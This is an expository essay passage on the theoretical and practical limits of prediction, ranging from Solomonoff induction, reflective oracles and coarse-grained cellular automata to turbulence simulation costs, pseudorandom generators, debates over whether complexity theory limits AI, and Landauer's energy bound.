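In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor with no limits on memory or time. It takes every program that could have produced the observations so far, gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote. After 010101, for example, the short program that prints "01" forever has a large weight, so the predictor predicts a 0. If the observations come from any computable process, the sum of the squared errors stays finite however long the sequence is, so the predictions become almost perfect. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that uses the same kind of weighting to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

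Neither can be part of a world to which it gives any weight. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor, finds which bit it rates as more likely, and prints the other one, as in the lamp example. The program's output is a computable sequence on which the predictor never improves, so no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor does succeed on all of them, so it is not computable. A world that contained it would not be computable either, so the predictor would give that world no weight.

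The same problem arises when two AIXI agents meet. Each treats the rest of the world as a computable process, but that world includes the other agent, which is not computable. Limiting the predictor to programs that run for at most t steps does not solve the problem, because considering all of those programs takes more than t steps, as in the argument against a program P that outruns all others.

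Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, say that a predictor that is part of the world it predicts lacks a "grain of truth", a term from game theory. To have one, it must give the true world a probability above zero. Otherwise it may still predict well, but the usual proof that it will learn to predict correctly does not apply.

### Fixed points as a repair

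The two main repairs use the same idea as Simon's election forecast. They make the response to a prediction vary continuously with the prediction, which guarantees that at least one prediction will still be correct after the response.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program print 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

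Suppose the lamp's program queries the oracle about whether the lamp will come on with a probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the lamp comes on with a probability of exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem shows that the answers to all such questions can be consistent at the same time.

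Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to define a class of worlds that includes the agents who reason about them. An agent that reasons over this class has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true world a nonzero probability from the start, even when it faces others like itself. However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can only make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, and there is no general way to tell when they have settled.

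Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a long program will eventually print. The probabilities are like prices in a market where simulated traders buy and sell statements. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each trader's purchases must vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are suitable prices for the algorithm to find each day.

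A statement can be about its own price, such as "today's price for this statement is below 0.5." Traders would profit by buying it if the price were well below 0.5, because the statement would be true, and by selling it if the price were well above 0.5, because the statement would be false. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 0.5. Logical induction therefore remains reasonable about its own predictions, but it is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees do not specify how long it takes to become reliable.

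Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. These agents can predict one another consistently, which avoids the endless regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict". Each agent also treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two copies of such an agent would cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice.

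This removes the logical obstacle to mutual prediction, but not the computational one. The ideal agents still rely on an oracle that nobody can build, and a real agent can consider only a small fraction of the worlds it might inhabit.

### Can a predictor know how far it can see?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos and claims that no algorithmic agent can work out its own prediction horizon in every chaotic environment. This horizon is the longest time over which the agent's forecasts stay within the permitted error from every starting state.

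The paper only sketches a proof that the horizon is uncomputable, and a crucial step is missing. A full proof would have to show how to turn any program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops. Ganguly asserts a connection with the halting problem but does not construct such an environment.

If chaos makes prediction errors certain to exceed the limit eventually, a program that has the environment's exact rule can find the prediction horizon by checking one step ahead, then two, and so on until the errors exceed it. For a bounded system with a computable rule, this search should always end, except in borderline cases where the error exactly equals the limit. The usual horizon formula, which the paper also uses, gives an estimate directly.

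Ganguly also points out that, by Gödel's theorem, the agent's reasoning system cannot prove its own consistency. The system may still be able to prove how accurate its forecasts of a particular environment are. The halting problem implies that no program can correctly check every claim about every predictor, but this was already known, and Ganguly does not claim to have proved anything new about incompleteness or chaos. In practice, weather services estimate their forecast horizon from past forecasts rather than from a proof.

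## The view that these limits seldom matter in practice

Many scientists accept that some systems are irreducible and some questions undecidable, but doubt that this matters much for real forecasts, because forecasts usually need only approximate, large-scale answers about ordinary cases.

In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) reply to Wolfram that irreducibility would make physics hopeless only if forecasts had to be infinitely precise. A physical model is usually accurate only down to a certain scale, so its predictions about finer details would be of little interest even if someone could calculate them. The physicist Didier Sornette goes further in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), calling the message of irreducibility misleading. The air molecules in a room move chaotically, yet the air's pressure, volume and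 temperature obey the simple gas law pV = nRT.

### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only some large-scale quantities. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a single value that depends on its pattern, and looked for a new rule that predicts the blocks' values without using the cells inside them.

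Let P(x) be the value of block x, let f stand for N steps of the original rule, and let g be the coarse rule. For any three neighbouring blocks, the rules must satisfy

P(f(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

On the left, one runs the original rule for N steps and then finds the value of the middle block. On the right, one finds the values of the three blocks first and then runs the coarse rule g for one step. The two results must agree exactly for every starting pattern. The attempt fails if two sets of blocks start with the same values but lead to different values N steps later, because g would need to have two different outputs for the same input.

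Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns, but grouping its cells into blocks of three turns it into the very simple Rule 128. Rule 146 makes a cell black in three cases: when the cell and both its neighbours are black (111), when only its left neighbour is black (100), and when only its right neighbour is black (001). A block counts as black (1) if all three of its cells are black, and as white (0) otherwise. The table shows what happens to three black blocks in a white row.

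| Step | Cells under Rule 146 | Block values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

To see why this always works, suppose three neighbouring cells are black, and call the five cells above them in the previous row a, b, c, d and e. The middle black cell came from b, c and d, which must be 111, 100 or 001. If they were 100, the left cell would have come from a, 1 and 0, but neither 010 nor 110 produces a black cell. If they were 001, the right cell would have the same problem. So b, c and d were all black, which means a and e must have been black too.

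Three neighbouring black cells can come only from five black cells one step earlier, those five only from seven the step before, and those seven only from nine the step before that. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks follow Rule 128, in which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

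Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut that makes simulation unnecessary. A block will be black after 3,000 steps of Rule 146 exactly when it and the 1,000 blocks on each side are black now. But this forecast is often uninformative. In a random row, only one block in 512 is black after three steps, and about one in 33,000 after six. The coarse rule is therefore almost always correct in predicting "white", but "white" covers seven of the eight possible patterns in a block. The forecast is informative only for rows that start with long black stretches.

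### The search through all 256 rules

For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 65,534 ways to label the patterns of a four-cell block black or white, leaving out the two that give every pattern the same label. They also tried all the labellings for smaller blocks. For larger blocks, they also allowed more than two labels. They started by giving just two patterns the same label. If this broke the condition, they merged the labels that caused the conflict and continued until the condition held or only one label was left.

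They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including some with random-looking or complex behaviour. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They did not know whether one exists at a larger block size.

In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search for two-colour coarse rules to blocks of seven. Trying every labelling would have taken about 10²⁸ years, even at a thousandth of a second each. Their program labels the patterns one at a time, works out which other labels each choice forces, and backtracks as soon as the condition fails. It found 56 new reductions from one rule to another, all with blocks of five or six. It still found no coarse version of the same 16 rules, but nobody has proved that none exists.

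Some of the successful reductions predict little of interest. Rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules known to be universal, reduces to Rule 0, in which every cell turns white after one step. The reduction groups cells into blocks of five and counts a block as black if it shows 01010 and as white otherwise. Under Rule 110, that pattern can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so every later block is white. The forecast is exact, but all we learn from it is that an impossible pattern will not appear. Many of Song and Grochow's new reductions are of this kind.

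In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this example may seem trivial and offer a better one. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed a universal automaton whose cells can have 14 values. Grouping its cells in blocks of two gives a coarse version with four values, in which every cell keeps its value. This version correctly predicts where three kinds of lasting structure will remain, and leaves out the complicated activity around them. However, Albert and Culik had left part of their rule table unspecified, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in.

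A coarse model can also be as hard to predict as the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of Rule 110 into blocks of 12 and merged only patterns whose differences have no lasting effect. The coarse version needs 2,965 values rather than one for each of the 4,096 possible patterns, so its rule table is shorter. But it still shows all the long-term behaviour of Rule 110, including its ability to carry out any computation, so there is no shortcut to predicting it.

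Even the trivial reduction to Rule 0 is impossible for Rule 30, because every pattern can recur. To find a row that leads to a given pattern, one can choose the two rightmost cells freely and then work leftwards. Changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's new value, so exactly one choice of left neighbour works at each step. Every pattern therefore has exactly four predecessors.

Because all patterns of the same length have equally many predecessors, a row of Rule 30 that starts out completely random stays completely random. A forecaster can therefore say confidently that about half the cells will be black after a million steps. This statistical prediction is useful, and it is possible even though every attempt to coarse-grain Rule 30 has failed. However, it is no better than a prediction that about half of a million coin tosses will land heads.

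### Why coarse versions are common

Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse versions, because the condition is very strict. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules satisfied it for some labelling. Among randomly chosen automata with four values per cell, only about one in 16 million did. They say this is because the rule for blocks is far from random. For blocks of four, its table contains 16,384 bits, but the eight bits of the original rule determine all of them. The table must therefore contain many regularities, some of which may make a coarse description possible.

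They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. They support this with experiments but do not prove it, and some experiments count reductions to Rule 0 as successes. Even if the conjecture is true, finding an informative coarse version may be very hard, since the number of possible labellings grows as 2 to the power 2ᴺ. Song and Grochow leave open whether some brute-force search is unavoidable.

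Sornette cites this work for the claim that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. The experiments do not support a claim this general, because they yielded no such variables for Rule 30. Sornette also argues that financial crashes have recognisable warning signs, and reports that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese share prices. He does not say in the essay how many of the group's warnings were false alarms, so these successes are hard to judge.

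### Gases and turbulence

Coarse-graining works well for a gas because its molecules change their motion much faster than its large-scale state changes. A molecule in ordinary air collides with others several billion times a second and travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. The collisions quickly even out differences within a small region, but they cannot change the region's total mass, momentum or energy. These can only spread to other regions, which takes much longer.

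Averages are also very reliable in a gas. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so random motion changes its density by less than one part in a hundred million. The density, temperature and average velocity of each small region are therefore enough to calculate how these quantities will change. Physicists call this a separation of scales.

Turbulence has no such separation. As in Lorenz's argument about the weather, each eddy contains slightly smaller and faster ones. Whatever cutoff size modellers choose, the largest eddies they leave out are almost as large and slow as the smallest ones they keep, so the effects of the missing eddies do not have time to average out.

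The equations contain products of velocities, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. If the wind alternates between 1 and 3 metres per second, its average speed is 2, but the average of its square is 5, not 4. A model that stores only the average wind cannot calculate this difference. One can derive an equation for it, but that equation contains averages of products of three velocities. The equation for those contains products of four, and so on without end.

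Engineers end this chain by estimating the effect of the small eddies with formulas fitted to experiments or detailed simulations. These formulas are good enough to help design aircraft, but nobody has found one that is reliable for all turbulent flows. The approach in Sornette's example of the air in a room can predict the pressure on the walls, but not the next gust through an open window.

Some large-scale questions are even undecidable. *More Really is Different* (2008) proves this for many properties of an infinite Ising lattice, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. According to *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012), such a lattice can contain the circuits of a universal computer, so calculating certain large-scale properties would reveal whether a program halts. The proof shows that questions about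 large scales are not necessarily easy. But as with the spectral gap, it requires an infinite lattice, so it does not limit forecasts about finite magnets.

### The argument that hard problems would keep AI weak

Critics of predictions about powerful AI have used complexity theory to argue that greater intelligence would bring little benefit. The technologist Ramez Naam pointed out that many real problems, such as simulating molecules, become much harder as they grow. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that the AI could at least copy itself.

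Gwern reconstructs the critics' argument as a series of premises. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, and agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals can, so it earns only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. If all this is true of each AI, then AIs as a group will have little effect. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but disputes the premises.

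The premise that most tasks are NP-hard assumes that an agent must always find the exact best answer, even for the hardest inputs. Gwern's main evidence against this assumption comes from the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard, and for 85,900 cities the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. Mathematicians have nevertheless found the shortest trip for a case of that size.

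By 2007 they had also found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest one, or less than 500 metres per 1,000 kilometres. They know this without knowing the shortest trip, because an easier version of the problem gives a minimum length for any trip. These cases also contradict the premise that agents can solve only small NP-hard problems.

An agent can accept approximate answers, use randomized methods, write a program for the particular kind of input it expects, or change its surroundings so that the hard problem does not arise. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that theorems about fully general methods place no practical limit on AI, because an agent only has to solve the cases it meets.

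The premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems is more defensible. Gwern replies that agents can differ greatly in the speed of their hardware and the quality of their programs, and that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. How much this helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A million times more computing power allows problems a thousand times larger if the work grows with the square of the size, but only about 20 more elements if the work doubles with each one added. The premise is therefore correct for problems with no better method than exhaustive search.

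Gwern also argues that slightly better solutions can bring much greater rewards. A small advantage can decide a race or a chess game, and small advantages accumulate. The chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3,358 in 2016, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating ever was about 2,882. This difference implies a score of about 94 per cent for Komodo against him. If one ignores draws, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Finally, Gwern argues that even AIs no more capable than people could change society greatly, because anyone with enough hardware could run millions of copies.

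These replies refute the claim that complexity theory proves AI must be weak. Gwern concludes that complexity classes at most show that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. But the replies about rewards and copies concern success in competition and do not show that an AI could predict much further ahead. For example, a slightly better weather forecast may be worth a great deal of money even if it reaches only a few hours further.

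### Where the hard cases are

A worst-case theorem matters less in practice when hard cases are rare. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes a 1991 finding that typical cases of many NP-complete problems are easy, and that hard cases occur near a critical value of some quantity.

The best-known example is the satisfiability problem, in which one has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. In the standard version, each condition names three settings and requires at least one of them. A random case with few conditions per variable usually has many solutions and a program soon finds one, while in a case with many conditions per variable, a program reaches contradictions sooner and can rule out whole groups of settings. The hardest random cases have about 4.3 conditions per variable, where a solution is about as likely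 to exist as not.

Cases that arise in practice usually have more structure than random ones, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Gwern cites a planning program that turned a standard test problem about satellites into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions, and solved it in 14.5 seconds. Random cases near the critical value can be too hard with only a thousand variables if the program has to prove that there is no solution.

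Accepting an approximate answer does not always make a hard problem easier. In the standard version of satisfiability, random settings satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied together. This is also a worst-case theorem. People who reject such theorems as unrealistic therefore have to rely on the cases being ordinary, because accepting some error is not always enough.

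### Materials that do not solve hard problems

Finding the lowest-energy state of some materials is NP-hard, but these materials may not reach that state when they cool. If they don't, a correct forecast of their behavior does not require solving the NP-hard problem.

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, in an irregular arrangement. The atoms cannot satisfy all these tendencies at once. For example, if three atoms can each point only up or down, at least two must point the same way, even if every pair tends to point opposite ways. *Computational Complexity in Physics* reports that Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass is NP-complete.

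If spin glasses always reached their lowest-energy state quickly, one could quickly solve any problem in NP by building the right spin glass and cooling it. Most computer scientists think no device can do this. A cooling spin glass should therefore often get stuck in a local minimum, a state in which every small change increases the energy even though a different arrangement has much lower energy.

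If someone dips two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, a film forms between the pegs and tends to shrink. Finding the shortest network that connects a set of points is NP-hard, but one author had claimed that soap films solve this problem quickly. Aaronson tested this claim in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but not always, and it failed more often with more pegs. He found no reason to think that soap films solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

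Finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary sequence of amino acids is NP-complete, but most natural proteins fold reliably into a particular shape. According to *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, only a small fraction of sequences fold reliably. Aaronson suggests that evolution probably selected proteins without local minima in which they could get stuck. Natural proteins are therefore unusually easy cases, which helps to explain why neural networks can often predict their shapes.

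An NP-hardness result may also depend on details that hardly affect the material. *Computational Complexity in Physics* notes that an efficient method can find the lowest-energy state of a flat, single-layer spin glass, but that the problem becomes NP-complete with a second layer. The extra layer presumably makes little difference to the material's large-scale properties.

This argument removes the need to find the lowest-energy state, but a forecaster may still have to simulate the cooling step by step to predict which state the material reaches. The local minimum a spin glass reaches can depend on its starting state and cooling rate. Often the exact minimum does not matter, because many local minima have almost the same energy and magnetisation.

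For some quantum systems, even a local energy minimum is hard for an ordinary computer to find. *Local minima in quantum systems* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a system exchanges heat with cold surroundings, a quantum computer can always find a local minimum efficiently by imitating the cooling. For an ordinary computer, even predicting the state of a single particle in any local minimum is hard, assuming that quantum computers are more powerful than ordinary ones. The proof of hardness uses systems in which every local minimum is also the lowest-energy state. Nature may therefore easily reach a state that an ordinary computer cannot predict.

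### Sequences that are unpredictable on average

If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, pseudorandom generators produce sequences that nobody can feasibly predict, even in ordinary cases. A pseudorandom generator is a fast, deterministic program that turns a short random string of bits, the seed, into a much longer string. No program that runs in polynomial time can distinguish that longer string from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that this property is equivalent to unpredictability, which means that someone who knows the program and all its earlier output, but not the seed, cannot feasibly guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

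One example is a generator that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub designed in the 1980s. Its owner multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a public number N. The owner then squares a secret starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and repeats the process with each new remainder. Each remainder gives a 1 if it is odd and a 0 if it is even. If N is 11 × 23 = 253 and the starting number is 3, the remainders are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71 and 234, so the output is 11001010.

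In practice N would have hundreds of digits. Mathematicians have proved that anyone who could predict the generator's bits noticeably better than chance could also find the two prime factors of N efficiently, and no one knows how to do that on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could factor N efficiently, but cryptographers have designed other generators that they expect to resist quantum computers too.

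The obstacle here is computation, and more data would not remove it. A typical seed has 128 bits, and a few hundred bits of output are usually consistent with only one seed. A predictor with unlimited computing power could find that seed by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but a computer testing a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Coarse-graining, or predicting a summary of the bits rather than each bit, does not help either. If some quickly computable summary of the next thousand bits were more predictable than the same summary of a thousand coin tosses, it could be used to tell the bits from the tosses, which the definition rules out. A forecaster can predict that about 500 of the bits will be 1s, but no more accurately than they could predict the number of heads in a thousand tosses of a fair coin.

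A sequence can look random and still be predictable in this sense. In 1985 Wolfram proposed using Rule 30 for encryption, with a secret starting row and the values of one cell as the output. In 1991 Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that a small computer could recover the starting row from the output, even for rows of 300 cells or more, which have far too many possible starting values to try them all.

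Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. A proof that one-way functions exist would also resolve a famous open problem by showing that P and NP are different. Most cryptographers nevertheless believe that one-way functions exist, and encryption on the internet depends on it.

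Those who think the limits seldom matter can reply that a predictor may find a way around the generator. *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that some encryption would defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would stop it from achieving its aims in other ways. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has stolen keys, tampered with hardware and exploited software errors instead of solving the underlying mathematical problems. Similarly, someone who steals a generator's seed can predict all of its output.

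There is also no evidence that the state of the weather or the economy is as hard to infer from observations as the state of a good pseudorandom generator. But people can make their own behaviour this unpredictable when they have a reason to. If a security company uses a good generator to choose its patrol routes and keeps the seed secret, a burglar cannot predict tonight's route from earlier ones, no matter how many nights he has watched or how well he knows the guards.

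## How much computing classical simulations need and how much physics allows

If nobody knows a shortcut and no coarser model preserves the quantities that matter, a forecaster has to simulate the system. The computation required depends on the system, the algorithm and the level of detail. Physics limits how much computation is possible with a given amount of matter and energy.

### Turbulence in full detail

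The amount of computation needed to simulate a turbulent flow depends mainly on its Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the typical speed of the flow, L is the size of its largest eddies, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For water, ν is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, so stirring a cup of water at 20 cm per second, with eddies 5 cm across, gives a Reynolds number of about 10,000.

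A direct numerical simulation solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid fine enough to show even the smallest eddies. *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020) derives the size of this grid from the ratio between the largest and smallest eddies. The largest eddies pass most of their energy on to smaller ones in a time of about L/U, so each kilogram of fluid loses energy at a rate ε of about U³/L. Viscosity turns this energy into heat when the eddies have shrunk to a size of about η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4). Substituting U³/L for ε gives

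L/η = (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4)

The grid therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in three dimensions. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, because the calculation goes wrong if the fluid crosses more than a fraction of a grid cell in one step. Simulating one turnover of the largest eddies takes about Re^(3/4) steps, so the total work grows as Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³.

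Ignoring constant factors, simulating the cup of water takes a billion grid points and a thousand time steps, or a trillion updates. Doubling the Reynolds number multiplies the grid points by 4.8 and the steps by 1.7, so the simulation needs eight times as many updates.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The New Frontier of Fluid Turbulence Simulations* (2026) describes the largest simulation of this kind so far. P. K. Yeung and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran it on Frontier, a supercomputer that performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Their cubic grid had 32,768 points along each side, or 35 trillion in all. By the definition above, the Reynolds number was about 190,000, the value for air with eddies a metre across and gusts of about three metres per second. The laboratory gives it as 2,500 because it uses a definition based on the size of medium-sized eddies. Yeung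 says that simulations are now "within reach of experiments" in the range of eddy sizes they cover.

The simulated fluid had no walls or obstacles, and the full grid ran only in short bursts, each covering less than 1 per cent of the time the largest eddies take to turn over. One turnover would have taken about 300,000 steps of 13 seconds of computing each, or 45 days on almost half the machine. Short bursts were enough because Yeung's team wanted statistics of the smallest eddies.

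A light wind near the ground, with eddies a kilometre across and gusts of one metre per second, has a Reynolds number about 350 times higher. The cube rule implies that simulating it for the same number of turnovers would take over 40 million times as much work. Computers have become about a million times more powerful every 25 years since the first such simulations in the 1970s. If that continued, they would be able to run this simulation in about another 30 years. Even then, the finite prediction horizon of turbulence would prevent a long forecast of any particular gust.

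At the American Physical Society's 2019 fluid dynamics meeting, Philippe Spalart of Boeing estimated that a hundred times more computing power raises the Reynolds number researchers can simulate in a channel only about threefold. The cube rule alone would allow a factor of 4.6, but the flow near a channel's walls needs extra detail.

Engineers save far more computation by leaving out the small eddies. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) compares methods for simulating the thin turbulent layer that forms along a flat plate. The computation needed to simulate every eddy grows as Re^2.91. If formulas replace the small eddies and the flow next to the surface, it grows as Re^1.14. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number then multiplies the computation by about 14 instead of about 800.

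This difference matters for aircraft, which fly at Reynolds numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸, according to *HPC Requirements of Hi-Fi Flow Simulations for Aerodynamic Applications* (2020). *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* describes the coarser method as a practical way to simulate whole aircraft accurately.

### Many bodies, and an algorithm that saves most of the work

In a simulation of n stars, every star attracts every other, so a direct calculation must add up about n²/2 forces at each step. For a trillion stars, this is 5 × 10²³ pairs. At 20 operations per pair, a computer as fast as the Frontier supercomputer would need about four months for a single step.

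In 1987, Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published a much faster method, the fast multipole method. It groups nearby bodies, groups the groups, and calculates the forces between distant groups instead of between their individual bodies. This works because a distant cluster of stars attracts almost as if all its mass were at one point, and a few extra numbers describing its shape make the approximation more accurate. For a given accuracy, the work grows only in proportion to the number of bodies. Even at ten thousand operations per body, a step with a trillion bodies would take the Frontier supercomputer about a hundredth of a second at full speed. Savings of this size make it possible to run simulations like the four-trillion-particle one in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025).

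Such a method would speed up turbulence simulations less, because their work per step is already almost proportional to the number of grid points. The multipole method greatly reduces the computing needed for each step, but not the number of steps. A forecast twice as far ahead still takes twice as many steps, and chaos may require the steps to be more accurate as well.

Reif and Tate (1993), in *The complexity of N-body simulation*, proved that long-run prediction can be hard whatever the algorithm. They asked whether one of n electrically charged particles, whose starting positions and velocities are known exactly, will reach a given region within a given time. This question is PSPACE-hard, even when the time limit and the number of digits in the starting description grow only as a power of n. A method that always answered it quickly could be used to solve quickly every problem that a computer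 can solve with a modest amount of memory.

The proof builds a computer out of the particles in three stages:

1. A particle that bounces between mirrors can carry out a computation, with the contents of the tape encoded in its position, much as in Moore's box.
2. Electrically charged plates can replace the mirrors, because a plate repels a particle that approaches its centre at the same angle at which a mirror would reflect it.
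3. Swarms of moving charged particles can replace the plates, because their average force stays almost the same as a plate's for an exponentially long time.

Moore needed fixed mirrors or an artificial force field, whereas Reif and Tate used only the ordinary inverse-square force between charges. Reif and Tate also showed that a step-by-step simulation needs only modest memory if the particles never come too close, although it may need exponentially many steps.

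Reif and Tate's proof uses repulsive forces, so it does not cover stars, which only attract each other. It also concerns only the worst case, in which the particles start in exactly the right places. Reif and Tate warn that quantum effects could prevent anyone from building such a system. If P and PSPACE are different, their result rules out a fast formula that works for every system of charges, but it gives no reason to think that a typical star cluster can act as a computer.

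### How detailed a simulated brain would have to be

The level of detail in a simulation can affect how much computing power it needs far more than the choice of algorithm does. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, and these estimates differ by a factor of 10³².

| What the simulation represents | Operations per second |
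|---|---|
| Impulses of whole nerve cells (John von Neumann, 1958) | 10¹¹ |
| Signals at every synapse, the junction between two nerve cells | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
| More complicated processing within each nerve cell | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and other small structures inside the cells | about 10²¹ |
| Random motion of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Von Neumann assumed that the brain has ten billion nerve cells that each handle about 14 impulses per second, which gives a total of 1.4 × 10¹¹ impulses per second. The Frontier supercomputer is fast enough for this estimate and for all the estimates based on synapses, but it would have to be 10²⁵ times faster to simulate the brain's molecules.

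Nobody knows which row is right. If molecular motion averages out within each cell, as it does in a gas, a simulation can ignore it. If small differences grow into large ones, as in turbulence, leaving them out will eventually make the simulated brain behave differently from the real one. AI Impacts cites evidence that nerve cells can behave chaotically, with errors growing noticeably in less than a second, and suspects that some parts of the brain have no level at which the details average out. In that case, even the most detailed simulation could not predict a particular brain's behavior for long, because nobody could measure the brain's starting state precisely enough. The simulation might still behave like a typical human brain, which is a much easier standard to meet.

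Most of the neuroscientists in an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom thought simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. But computing power is not the only obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, few enough for any laptop to simulate, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986. Yet according to AI Impacts, nobody had made a simulated worm behave like a real one by 2023.

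### The heat from erasing information

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. A memory cell that may contain either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At temperature T, erasing one bit therefore releases heat of at least

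E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose a computer simulates a brain molecule by molecule, at 10⁴³ operations per second, and each operation erases one bit. It would draw at least 3 × 10²² watts, about 170,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 10²¹ operations per second, the estimate for proteins, the minimum would be about 3 watts, less than a real brain uses.

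Present computers are far from this limit. Frontier draws roughly 20 megawatts, which works out to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. This is several billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit, although each operation involves many bits.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer does not have to erase one at every operation. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Fredkin and Toffoli's colliding balls do this, because running their motion backwards restores the starting arrangement.

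Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation reversibly. It records every step, copies the final answer, and then runs backwards, undoing each step instead of erasing the record. This takes about twice as long and may require a lot of extra memory. If only one in a billion operations erased a bit, the minimum power for the molecular simulation would fall to 3 × 10¹³ watts, somewhat more than humanity uses today.

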